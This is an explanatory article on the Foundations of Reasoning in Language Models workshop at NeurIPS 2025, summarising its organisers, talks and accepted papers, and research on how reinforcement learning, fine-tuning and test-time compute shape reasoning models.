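# The Foundations of Reasoning in Language Models (FoRLM) workshop at NeurIPS 2025

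## What was the FoRLM workshop?

The workshop on Foundations of Reasoning in Language Models (FoRLM) was a one-day event held in San Diego on Sunday 7 December 2025. It was part of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest yearly conferences in machine learning. The workshop examined how language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, solve problems that take several steps, such as coding or chess problems. The organisers aimed to show how reasoning emerges, where it fails and how researchers can improve it systematically, according to the workshop's home page, *Foundations of Reasoning in Language Models* (FoRLM, 2025).

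*Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025* (Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, 2025) describes a NeurIPS workshop as an informal venue for discussing work in progress. Teams of researchers propose topics, NeurIPS selects among the proposals, and each chosen team runs an in-person programme of seven to nine hours. FoRLM was one of more than two dozen workshops scheduled for that Sunday. Another, *What Can('t) Transformers Do?*, covered the theoretical limits of the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.

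### The vocabulary

A school arithmetic problem is enough to explain the basic terms. A teacher buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 59 pencils. How many are left?

A language model might answer "25" immediately, or it might first write "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25". This intermediate text is called a *chain of thought*. Models produce text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each new token can draw on all the text before it. Once the model has written 84, it only has to subtract, whereas to answer immediately it has to do both steps at once.

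A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in ordinary text. Lecture slides from the University of Washington call this stage pre-training and everything after it post-training. A base model does not reliably answer questions. Given the pencil problem, it may well produce another exercise, because exercises in its training text tend to come in lists. One of the slides shows "What is 2+2?" followed by more sums.

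*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is post-training by imitation. Developers pair a question with a good answer, such as the worked solution above, and train the model to reproduce it. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains the model on its own attempts. The model might answer the pencil question eight times, while a small program checks whether each final number is 25. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and training makes the successful text more likely. A common algorithm for this, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at the same problem. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above average and a wrong one is 0.25 below. When the program checks only the final number, an attempt that reads "7 × 12 = 82, and 82 − 59 = 25" earns full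 reward, although it contains two mistakes that cancel out.

Developers use these methods, alone or together, to turn a base model into a *reasoning model*, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers. On a hard problem the chain can run to thousands of tokens, including checks, dead ends and fresh starts. Researchers call the computation used in answering *test-time compute*. Two ways to use it are to have the model write a longer chain, or to ask it the same question ten times and take the most common answer. Chen, Lu and colleagues mention both approaches in an abstract on FoRLM's *Accepted papers* (2025) and try to explain mathematically why they work.

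### Organisers and questions

Eight researchers organised FoRLM, and four of them had backgrounds in the theory of reinforcement learning and sequential decisions, where an algorithm learns from limited feedback. FoRLM's *Organizers* lists their affiliations at the time. Audrey Huang, a doctoral student at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, was applying that theory to language models. Adam Block of Columbia University designed efficient algorithms with provable guarantees. Dylan J. Foster and Akshay Krishnamurthy, both at Microsoft Research, worked on interactive decision making, and Krishnamurthy was particularly interested in problems where feedback is scarce.

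The other four broadened the range of expertise. Sadhika Malladi, a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research who was about to join UC San Diego, used the mathematics of deep learning to design training algorithms. Will Merrill, who was at the Allen Institute for AI and about to move to the Toyota Technical Institute at Chicago, studied what transformers can and cannot compute. Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University worked on statistical tools for making models robust. Pavel Izmailov was a researcher at Anthropic and was due to start a post at New York University in autumn 2025. He had helped build OpenAI's o1 and then Anthropic's Claude 3.7, both commercial reasoning models.

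On NeurIPS's *Foundations of Reasoning in Language Models* page, the organisers posed three questions. How do language models solve complex tasks, and what still defeats them? What fundamental obstacles stand in the way of better reasoning? Which new algorithms could overcome those obstacles? FoRLM's *Call for papers* (2025) divided the field more finely, into five areas:

- Models of reasoning: theories and analyses of what models do, including backtracking, sudden "aha moments" and the growth of reasoning length during training.
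- Principled algorithmic interventions: new methods for training or for answering, among them better ways to explore possible solutions and to check them.
- Diagnostics and evaluations: tasks and metrics that probe reasoning, and studies of the mechanisms inside a model.
- Representational and architectural questions: how a model's design, its depth for instance, helps or limits it, and whether alternatives to the transformer do better.
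- Training paradigms and the emergence of reasoning: how the ability arises across the stages of training, and how a model might improve itself.

The call welcomed negative results in all of these. It did not list faithfulness, the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what actually produced the answer, but at least half a dozen of the accepted papers deal with it. SCALR, another workshop that shared three of FoRLM's four invited speakers, did list faithfulness in its call, *The First Workshop on Test-time Scaling and Reasoning Models*.

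### The rules, and how much weight the papers bear

FoRLM had a single track for papers of up to nine pages, not counting references. The track was non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could later submit the same paper to a journal or conference. Review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers could see the authors' names.

The review process was also quick. The organisers moved the submission deadline from 3 to 8 September 2025, but NeurIPS required all workshops to make their decisions by 22 September and allowed no extensions. The five extra days for authors therefore left reviewers only two weeks. Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues ask organisers to recruit enough reviewers for three reviews per paper. By that standard, the papers FoRLM accepted would alone have needed about 300 reviews in those two weeks.

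The workshop did not accept work already published at an archival venue, including papers accepted by the main NeurIPS conference. Authors could submit work they had also sent to the main conference, as long as it had not been accepted there. This rule kept the material new, but it also excluded the papers that had just passed a more demanding review. A FoRLM paper is best read as a preprint that some specialists found worth discussing. Acceptance is weak evidence that its proofs or experiments are sound, and the workshop's list doesn't include the number of submissions needed to calculate an acceptance rate.

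### The day

FoRLM's *Schedule* ran from 8:50 in the morning to 17:15.

| Time | Session |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | Invited talk: Azalia Mirhoseini (Stanford University), on test-time compute and self-improvement |
| 9:45 | Contributed talks: *Reasoning Through Chess*; *GEPA* |
| 10:15 | Poster session 1 |
| 11:30 | Invited talk: Aviral Kumar (Carnegie Mellon University), on exploration in chains of thought |
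| 13:45 | Invited talk: Nathan Lambert (Allen Institute for AI), on training the open model Olmo 3 Think |
| 14:30 | Contributed talks: *OpenThoughts*; *Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* |
| 15:00 | Poster session 2 |
| 16:15 | Invited talk: Michael Hahn (Saarland University), on what the transformer design allows |

The invited talks took three hours, and the contributed talks and posters took three and a half. This fits the advice from Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues to leave more room for contributed work and discussion. According to FoRLM's *Speakers*, the four invited speakers combined university research with practical model building. For example, Mirhoseini had worked on Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and Lambert led post-training at his institute.

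The contributed talks came from the accepted papers, and their abstracts are in FoRLM's *Contributed Talks*. Lucas Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained a model to reason about chess. Lakshya A Agrawal and colleagues presented GEPA, a method that improves a model's instructions by having a model comment in plain language on its failures. OpenThoughts, by Etash Kumar Guha and 49 co-authors, is a project to build open training data for reasoning models. Fangcong Yin and colleagues asked whether a model that learns two simple skills separately can combine them. Hashimoto, one of the organisers, co-authored the OpenThoughts paper. NeurIPS rules barred organisers from giving talks at their own workshop and from judging submissions from their own institution, but not from being authors.

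On 10 December 2025, Lambert posted an hour-long re-recording of his NeurIPS talks in *Reasoning & Inference Compute*, a section of the newsletter Interconnects. FoRLM is not among the 102 workshops that NeurIPS (2026) chose from 454 valid proposals for its December 2026 meetings in Sydney, Paris and Atlanta, though mathematical reasoning and post-training each have a workshop there.

### The accepted papers

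FoRLM's own list also happens to have 102 entries, with 31 in the morning poster session and 71 in the afternoon one. Its header wrongly reads "ICML 2025 Workshop on Reasoning"; ICML is a different conference. Mathematics is the most common test domain, and many of the experiments use Qwen and Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. More than a dozen papers introduce a new benchmark, and a smaller number prove theorems.

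The evidence behind the workshop's papers is very uneven. The OpenThoughts team ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on how to put together training data. Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet, by contrast, propose a scheme in which a model would judge a problem's difficulty before starting on it, and they say they have not tested it.

The list does not sort papers by topic, but it is easy to find one for each of the five areas in the call.

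*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) is an example of work on models of reasoning. It describes a case where transformers gave every item a position in an abstract space, like a map drawn from a list of road segments. Even items never seen together in training had a meaningful relation to each other. Models are usually thought to store facts in a lookup table, where A goes with B and B goes with C. Getting from A to a distant item would then mean chaining many lookups, which is hard to learn. The transformers learned this task easily, which a table of local links could not explain, because the positions turned the long chain into a single step.

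This is puzzling because training required only the local links, which a table could have stored, and the map is not a simpler solution. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trace the map to a spectral bias, a tendency of the training process itself to pick up the broad structure of a network of facts. They show the same tendency in Node2Vec, an older algorithm that assigns coordinates to the points of a network. The paper has since appeared in the 2026 Proceedings of Machine Learning Research, an archival series, after a fuller review than the workshop's.

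During RLVR, answers grow longer, often with filler. Vaishnavi Shrivastava and colleagues introduced GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization) in *Sample More to Think Less* (2025) to counter this side effect. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes the steps. For each problem, the model writes a larger group of attempts than usual. The attempts are ranked by shortness or by reward per token, and only a fixed number from the top are kept. GRPO then runs on that subset alone. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the pencil question and the filter keeps the four shortest, of which three end in 25 and one in 23. Training makes the three attempts ending in 25 more likely and the one ending in 23 less likely. The four longer attempts have no effect, whether right or wrong. The reward still depends only on correctness, so the pressure to be brief comes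 entirely from the selection.

On Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, GFPO preserved accuracy and cut the growth in answer length by up to 85%. For example, if ordinary GRPO had lengthened answers from 1,000 tokens to 2,000, cutting 85% of that growth would bring them down to 1,150. Training takes more compute because the model has to write more attempts, but this happens only once, while the shorter answers save compute every time the model is used.

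For UQ, one of the evaluations, Fan Nie, Ken Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, on subjects from theoretical computer science to science fiction. Questions that a whole community has failed to answer are both hard and realistic, whereas exam-style tests are often hard in artificial ways and real users' questions are often easy. Because the questions had no answer key, the team used language models to screen answers first and left the final verdict to human experts on an open platform. They reasoned that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In 2025 the best model passed the automatic screening on 15% of the questions, or about 75, and the experts had begun to confirm some of those answers as correct.

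Anand Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2025) took up a question of architecture: how a transformer keeps track of word order. The model decides which earlier tokens to use by matching a vector called a query against others called keys. In the popular method, rotary position embedding (RoPE), each vector turns through an angle that depends on its position. For one pair of coordinates, the match between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ is

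$$|q|\,|k|\cos\big(\phi_q - \phi_k + (m-n)\theta\big)$$

where $\theta$ is a fixed angle per step, and the angles $\phi_q$ and $\phi_k$ depend on what the tokens are. Content and position thus sit inside the same cosine, and the model cannot easily look for "the same word, anywhere" or "three places back, whatever is there". The proposed replacement, PoPE, takes content out of the angle. It did far better on a test built around exactly that distinction, and it held up on texts longer than any in training, where RoPE got much worse. The language models in the experiments had between 124 million and 774 million parameters, which is small, so the result is a good reason to try PoPE in a large model and no guarantee that it will help there.

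The example for training paradigms is STAT, a method from Yinghui He and colleagues (2025). Models that have already seen plenty of school mathematics often gain almost nothing from SFT on more of it. STAT uses a stronger model as a teacher. The teacher lists the skills that a set of problems requires, labels each problem with them, and records which skills the student model fails to apply. A student that multiplies 7 by 12 correctly but gets 84 − 59 wrong would train on more subtraction problems that require borrowing. In one version, the teacher gives more weight to existing problems that use the missing skills; in another, it writes new ones. Scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose by up to 7.5%, and scores on tests less similar to the training material rose by 4.6% on average. Applying GRPO afterwards raised scores further.

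## How are reasoning models trained, and what does reinforcement learning add?

Nathan Lambert's talk at the workshop covered the training of Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. Companies rarely disclose how they train such models, but the institute published its data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can check what each stage contributed. The talk's abstract in the workshop schedule lists three stages: midtraining, SFT on reasoning written by other models, and RLVR. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fourth stage, just before RLVR.

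### The stages of Olmo 3 Think

Ordinary pre-training took most of the time. The larger of the two models, with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained on 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. The whole run took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, which costs about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Everything after the base model took about nine of those days.

Midtraining continues next-token prediction on a smaller, richer dataset of 100 billion tokens, made up of mathematics, code, questions with answers, and selected web text. About 8% of the tokens, in more than three million documents, were reasoning written by other models. On the team's mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.5 to 59.8 during this stage, and the larger model's rose from 48.4 to 69.7. The dataset also contained a lot of synthetic mathematics, so the gains can't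 all be attributed to the reasoning texts. Still, a "base model" of this kind has already been trained on many chains of thought, which complicates any claim about what reinforcement learning adds to it.

For SFT, the team assembled about 2.3 million examples. The reasoning models QwQ-32B (from Alibaba's Qwen team) and DeepSeek R1 generated most of the chains of thought. For one large set of Python problems, QwQ-32B generated up to 16 solutions per problem, and the team kept those that passed automatic tests.

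The team then trained a 7B development model further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B, and its average over ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The same answers helped when the team paired each with a worse one from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of the size, and trained on the pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO shifts probability towards the better answer in each pair and away from the worse one, and it brought the average to 72.9. Apparently the model could no longer gain by copying Qwen3 32B, but it could still learn from the difference between a good answer and a poor one.

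RLVR came last, on roughly 105,000 prompts covering mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. Another language model scored the chat answers, so not every reward was verifiable in the strict sense. The attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens, so generating them took far more compute than learning from them. The 32B run used 20 machines to generate text and eight to update the model. After the first release, the team continued the same run for three more weeks and called the result Olmo 3.1.

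| Test (32B model) | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Longer RLVR (3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The model could solve two thirds of the AIME problems before any reinforcement learning. RLVR's largest gain by far was in following precise instructions, where a program can easily check the answer. Factual recall got slightly worse.

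The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the model it starts from. In a comparison on the 7B model, RLVR straight after SFT raised the average from 70.1 to 71.9, while DPO followed by RLVR raised it to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap of about two points is only suggestive. Similarly, in the workshop's chess study, several measurements taken after SFT predicted how strong a model would be after reinforcement learning.

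### Which examples are worth imitating?

More than 940,000 of the SFT examples for the smaller Olmo model used questions from OpenThoughts, the project behind the workshop's third contributed talk. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) divided data preparation into steps and ran more than 1,000 experiments, aiming to replace untested beliefs about reasoning data with measurements. A typical experiment changed one step, produced 31,600 examples, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them, and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The team held back four other tests until the end.

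Several choices made a clear difference:

- The source of the questions mattered a great deal. Among sources of programming questions, the best and worst differed by about 17 points on the overall average.
- A few good sources beat many. Mixing the top two programming sources gave 41.3, against 36.4 for the top 16.
- Harder questions helped. For code, the team kept those that a language model rated as difficult; for mathematics and science, those that drew the longest responses from a model. Compared with random selection, this added about 4 points in mathematics and 6 in code.
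- QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek R1, even though R1 scored 23 points higher on JEEBench, a test built from Indian engineering entrance exams.

Asking the teacher for 16 answers to each question was an easy way to enlarge the dataset, and it worked about as well as collecting more questions. Surprisingly, removing wrong answers did not help. In mathematics, training on a random selection of answers gave a score of 41.6, while training on the same number of answers checked by a GPT model gave 40.0. This may be because a chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer can still contain many useful steps, but the experiments do not establish this.

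The final dataset had 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in code and 100,000 in science. The model trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 53% on AIME 2025, 51% on recent LiveCodeBench problems and 54% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. In mid-2025 these were the best results for a model of its size with open training data. Its average over twelve tests was 55.3, slightly above AceReason (52.9) and Skywork (51.6), two models of similar size trained with reinforcement learning. So at that time, SFT alone could make a small model perform as well as RL did. Guha and colleagues did not study data for RL, and their results don't show what RL would have added. A follow-up, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), covers data for agentic models, which use tools to carry out tasks.

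### How GRPO works

Olmo's last stage used a variant of GRPO, and so do many of the experiments in the dispute over RLVR. As with the pencil problem, the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for its group. Standard GRPO then divides the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's rewards vary. For attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$, the result, called the *advantage*, is

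$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose four attempts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update applies these numbers to whole attempts: every token in the success becomes more likely and every token in a failure less likely, with a limit on the size of each change to keep training stable. If the successful attempt contains a pointless detour, the update reinforces the detour just as strongly as the step that cracked the problem. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

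When all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the group provides no training signal. Ettinger and colleagues therefore discard such groups and sample others to replace them.

They also leave out the division by the standard deviation. If the model solves a hard problem once in 16 attempts and a medium one eight times, the division gives a success on the hard problem an advantage of 3.87 and a success on the medium one an advantage of 1. Without the division, the advantages are 0.94 and 0.5. The division thus gives extra weight to problems that are nearly impossible or, by the same arithmetic, nearly trivial.

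### Does RLVR teach anything new?

GRPO can only reinforce text that the model already produces at least occasionally. This limit is why researchers have long argued about whether RLVR creates new abilities or just makes existing ones more reliable. Aviral Kumar's workshop talk partly covered ways to steer training attempts when ordinary sampling never finds a solution.

Much of the argument is about pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its benchmark score is the average over all problems. An RLVR model usually scores higher at $k = 1$ than the model it was trained from, but as $k$ grows into the hundreds or thousands, the original model often catches up and then scores higher. Some researchers concluded from this that RLVR narrows the range of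 problems a model can solve.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) reply in *Beyond Pass@k* that a large $k$ rewards guessing. A model that guesses the right number 2% of the time has a $1-0.98^{100}$, or roughly 87%, chance of at least one correct answer in 100 attempts, so pass@100 makes it look competent. They propose cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. At τ = 0.5, the guessing model scores zero because it is right far less than half the time.

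The two measures are closely related. Writing $G(\tau)$ for cover@τ, Dragoi and colleagues prove that

$$\text{pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,G(\tau)\,d\tau$$

Pass@k is a weighted average of cover@τ over all reliability levels τ, with more weight on the low ones as $k$ grows. At $k = 100$, about 87% of the weight falls below τ = 0.02. A high pass@100 therefore gives almost no information about whether a model can solve a problem reliably.

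Their experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained and so was not strictly a base model. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the starting model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 attempts. On a harder version, it beat the RLVR models at large $k$, but it lost that lead when the measure required success in just 2.5% of attempts. Across five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training set, it solved 1.1% of problems at least 80% of the time. GRPO raised that to 12.0%, and KL-Cov, a method that keeps the model's attempts from becoming too alike, raised it to 23.3%.

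This is a good answer to the crossover on problems with short numerical answers. It is less convincing for programming, where guessing won't pass a thorough set of tests. A model that solves a difficult problem only once in 50 attempts is also useful if a checker is available to identify the correct solution. Cover@τ is based only on final answers, so it can't distinguish sound reasoning from a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer.

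In an abstract on FoRLM's list of accepted papers, Soumya Rani Samineni and colleagues argue that the usual reinforcement learning setup is effectively supervised learning filtered by outcome. In the group of four above, every token in an attempt shares one advantage, so the update amounts to imitating the successful attempt with weight 1.73 and pushing away from each failure with weight 0.58. They tested this with Qwen-2.5 base models and Llama-3.2 instruct models on tasks including GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Repeated SFT on the model's own attempts, with both good and bad examples, did about as well as GRPO.

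Jin and colleagues concluded that RL mostly restores ability lost during SFT. But Vashishtha and colleagues found in their experiments that RL generalised to new counterfactual problems, which are questions about what would have happened if something had been different, while SFT did not.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Samineni and colleagues describe the form of the update, and an update that looks like SFT can still produce a model that generalises well. Their version of SFT also trains the model on its own attempts, whereas ordinary SFT trains it to imitate text from other sources, so one can fail where the other succeeds. Jin and colleagues' result applies to models that have already been through SFT, so it doesn't show what RL does to a base model without SFT. Handling new problems, as in Vashishtha and colleagues' work, doesn't require a new skill, because the model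 may already have had the skill but used it too rarely.

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) gives that last possibility considerable support. Fixing only the first two tokens of the 7B Olmo 3 base model's answers (a full stop with two line breaks, then "Okay") raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 competition problems from 42% to 78%. A version trained by RL directly from the base model scored 75%. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%. Length alone did not explain the effect, since some other openings produced answers twice as long and did worse than no cue.

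RL also made the model more likely to open with "Okay", raising the probability from 0.14 to 0.65. The trained model differed from the base model mainly in its first two tokens. The opening's effect comes at least partly from midtraining, where 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts begin with "Okay". To test this, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller midtraining mix and trained the model again. When its answers began with "Chicken", the model then solved 37.2% of the MATH-500 problems, up from 2.4% with the unedited mix.

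This also suggests an explanation for the pass@k crossover that does not depend on guessing. The untrained Olmo model would open with the good cue in about 14 of 100 attempts, which is often enough to solve many problems at least once but too rarely to score well on a single attempt.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared RL with SFT across nine pairs of models. They built a hybrid in which the base model writes the text while the reasoning model runs alongside. When the two disagree about the next token, the hybrid uses the reasoning model's internal activity to identify what kind of step is due, such as checking a result or backtracking, and adds a fixed pattern to the base model's activity to bring out that behaviour. This closed about 76% of the gap in scores between base and reasoning model for four models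 trained purely by RL, but 11% for four trained by SFT on DeepSeek R1's reasoning.

Venhoff and colleagues infer that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while SFT teaches it new ones. The claim about RL is better supported than the claim about SFT. A hybrid that works shows that the base model could already perform the steps, but one that fails might only show that the method was too crude to elicit them.

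At a much smaller scale, Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses. The trained models chose the best move 27–76% of the time, up from at most 8% before training. RL made facts stated in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed, more prominent inside the models, but it neither added nor removed information about the game. The models' representations of concepts like symmetry stayed weak, and they picked matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only a little over half the time.

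The evidence suggests that RLVR, at least in short runs on small and medium models, mostly brings out abilities the model already has and makes them more reliable. It doesn't rule out that RLVR can do more. Wang and colleagues' training runs lasted 300 steps, whereas Olmo 3.1 trained for about 2,300 and was still improving when the team ran out of compute.

### Improving the prompt instead

If two well-chosen tokens can match a course of RL, other changes to a model's input may also improve its results. GEPA, the method in the workshop's second contributed talk, changes the prompt. In the loop that Agrawal and colleagues describe in their FoRLM abstract, the system attempts some tasks and records its reasoning, tool use and results. A language model reads the record, diagnoses in words what went wrong and proposes a new prompt, which GEPA then tests. GEPA keeps a set of strong prompts with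 different merits, rather than only the best one overall, and combines the lessons from them.

GRPO reduces a failed attempt to a single number. A written diagnosis can be far more informative, for instance by including that the system searched for the wrong name and never checked the date. This helps explain how GEPA, which uses such diagnoses, beat GRPO by 10% on average over four tasks, and by up to 20%, with as few as one thirty-fifth of the attempts.

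The comparison shows that rewriting prompts can be a very efficient way to adapt a system to a task, although counting attempts leaves out the computation needed to write the reflections. Changing a model's weights may still be worthwhile. GRPO might overtake GEPA with a larger budget, and a change to the weights stays with the model, while a prompt helps only where someone uses it. In another workshop paper, Noah Ziems, Agrawal and colleagues combined the two approaches, using prompt optimisation with a form of GRPO for systems that make several model calls. Across classification, multi-step search and a privacy task, the combination was 5% more accurate on average than prompt optimisation alone.

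## When does a longer chain of thought help?

Training and prompt rewriting both aim to make each attempt better. A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more test-time compute on each question. Azalia Mirhoseini argued for this in the workshop's opening talk, and her abstract in FoRLM's schedule lists Weaver among her group's recent projects.

### Many attempts, and a way to choose between them

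Weaver, the method in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025), builds on repeated sampling. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, answered each question 100 times in four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. Averaged over the four tests, its first answer was right for 68.4% of the questions, but at least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of them (pass@100).

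A correct answer among 100 is of little use to someone who can't tell which one it is. Choosing the most common answer gave only 72.2% accuracy, because on many hard questions the model's most common answer is wrong. On another 19.7% of questions, the model produced a correct answer at least once, but the selection method picked a wrong one. This shortfall is called the *generation-verification gap*.

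Closing the gap requires a verifier, which is anything that scores answers. Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, is a perfect verifier, but few questions come as formal proofs. Weaver instead combines 33 imperfect verifiers. Some are language models prompted to judge answers, and others are reward models, which are trained to score them. Simply averaging the scores of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%, worse than taking the most common answer.

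A plain average gives a poor verifier as much weight as a good one. Suppose 30% of answers are right, verifier A approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and verifier B approves 60% and 50%. A plain average gives the same score to an answer that only A approves and an answer that only B approves, but if the verifiers' errors are independent, the first has a 61% chance of being right and the second has a 6% chance.

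Weaver estimates these error rates using few labelled answers. If the verifiers err independently, how often any two agree depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are right. The team estimated that share from a labelled 1% of the data, then chose the error rates that best fitted all the observed agreements. Weighting the verifiers by these estimates raised the average to 87.7%, slightly above the 86.7% that OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored with one attempt per question.

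Weaver generates 100 answers per question and runs more than 30 checks on each. Saad-Falcon and colleagues cut the compute needed for checking by up to 99.97% by training one small model to imitate the combined score, and kept about 98% of the accuracy. The assumption that verifiers make independent errors is a bigger concern, since language models tend to make similar mistakes. Gains shrank as more verifiers were added, which the team attributes to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also struggled on one set of very hard competition problems, where hardly any of the generated answers were right.

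### Exploring during training

Neither a verifier nor GRPO can help with a problem that the model never solves. Aviral Kumar discussed this limitation in his talk in terms of exploration, both during training and when the model answers.

Kumar's group published its training method a month after the workshop, in *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026). The group collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Several standard remedies did not work. Rewarding the model for less predictable text made its output increasingly random. Mixing in easier problems made matters worse, because the model kept improving on problems it could already sometimes solve while its progress on the hard ones stalled.

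POPE gives the model the opening of a human-written solution as a hint and instructs it to continue from there. The team tried openings of several lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model succeeded at least once. Each hard problem appears in training both with and without its hint. Only the model's own continuation affects the update, so the model isn't trained to reproduce the hint.

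| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| RL on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| RL on hard problems, with hints | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| RL on hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| The same, with hints | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

All scores are percentages, and the model got no hints during testing. It trained on the hard problems, so HMMT, a student mathematics competition, is the fairer test. The hints made the biggest difference when the problems included many easy ones.

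Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with a hint still helps once the hint is gone because reasoning models working from a hint often go back over earlier steps, and so also learn routes that start closer to the original problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the hint. It then did better with hints and worse without them, as their explanation predicts. POPE helps a model solve problems that its own sampling rarely solves, but it relies on outside help, so it is not evidence that RL can discover such solutions alone.

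### Exploring while answering

Within one long chain of thought, a model can sample repeatedly by guessing, checking the guess and trying again. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe this in *e3* with a very simple probability model. If each guess fails with probability $p$ and the checks are perfect, $k$ independent guesses all fail with probability $p^k$. At $p = 0.9$, ten guesses all fail 35% of the time and twenty all fail 12%. If the checks are worthless, the model has no basis for choosing among its guesses, so it is right 10% of the time however long it continues.

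A longer chain should help most where a model is better at checking answers than at finding them. Setlur and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on two tasks. In the number puzzle Countdown, the model could check a proposed equation much more easily than find one. After RL with short chains, it kept improving when given 8 to 16 times as many tokens as in training. In long multiplication, which the model was poor at checking, 16 times the tokens raised accuracy by 2% at most. Longer chains did help with multiplication after the team fine-tuned the model on worked examples that included checks and repeated the RL.

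Their full method, e3, trains on easy problems with a limit of 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones with a limit of 16,000. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025 and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025. The model kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, twice its training limit, while the other open models in their comparison gained almost nothing beyond 16,000.

A longer chain of thought helps less when it starts badly. In the abstract of a paper accepted at FoRLM, Baohao Liao and colleagues report that errors in the first reasoning step disproportionately harm the reasoning that follows. They used a reward model to discard weak first steps, which reduced the computation needed to answer by up to 70% with no loss of accuracy.

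### Which tasks carry over to longer inputs?

Michael Hahn's talk was about limits that follow from the transformer's design. A good example is computing the parity of a string of bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a chain of thought can write the running parity as 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the entry before it and the next bit, and the last entry is the answer. The chain needs one entry per bit.

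Without a chain of thought, the model has to process all the bits at once, and flipping any one of them flips the answer. A transformer can compute this in principle, but only with very finely balanced weights, which ordinary training rarely finds for long strings.

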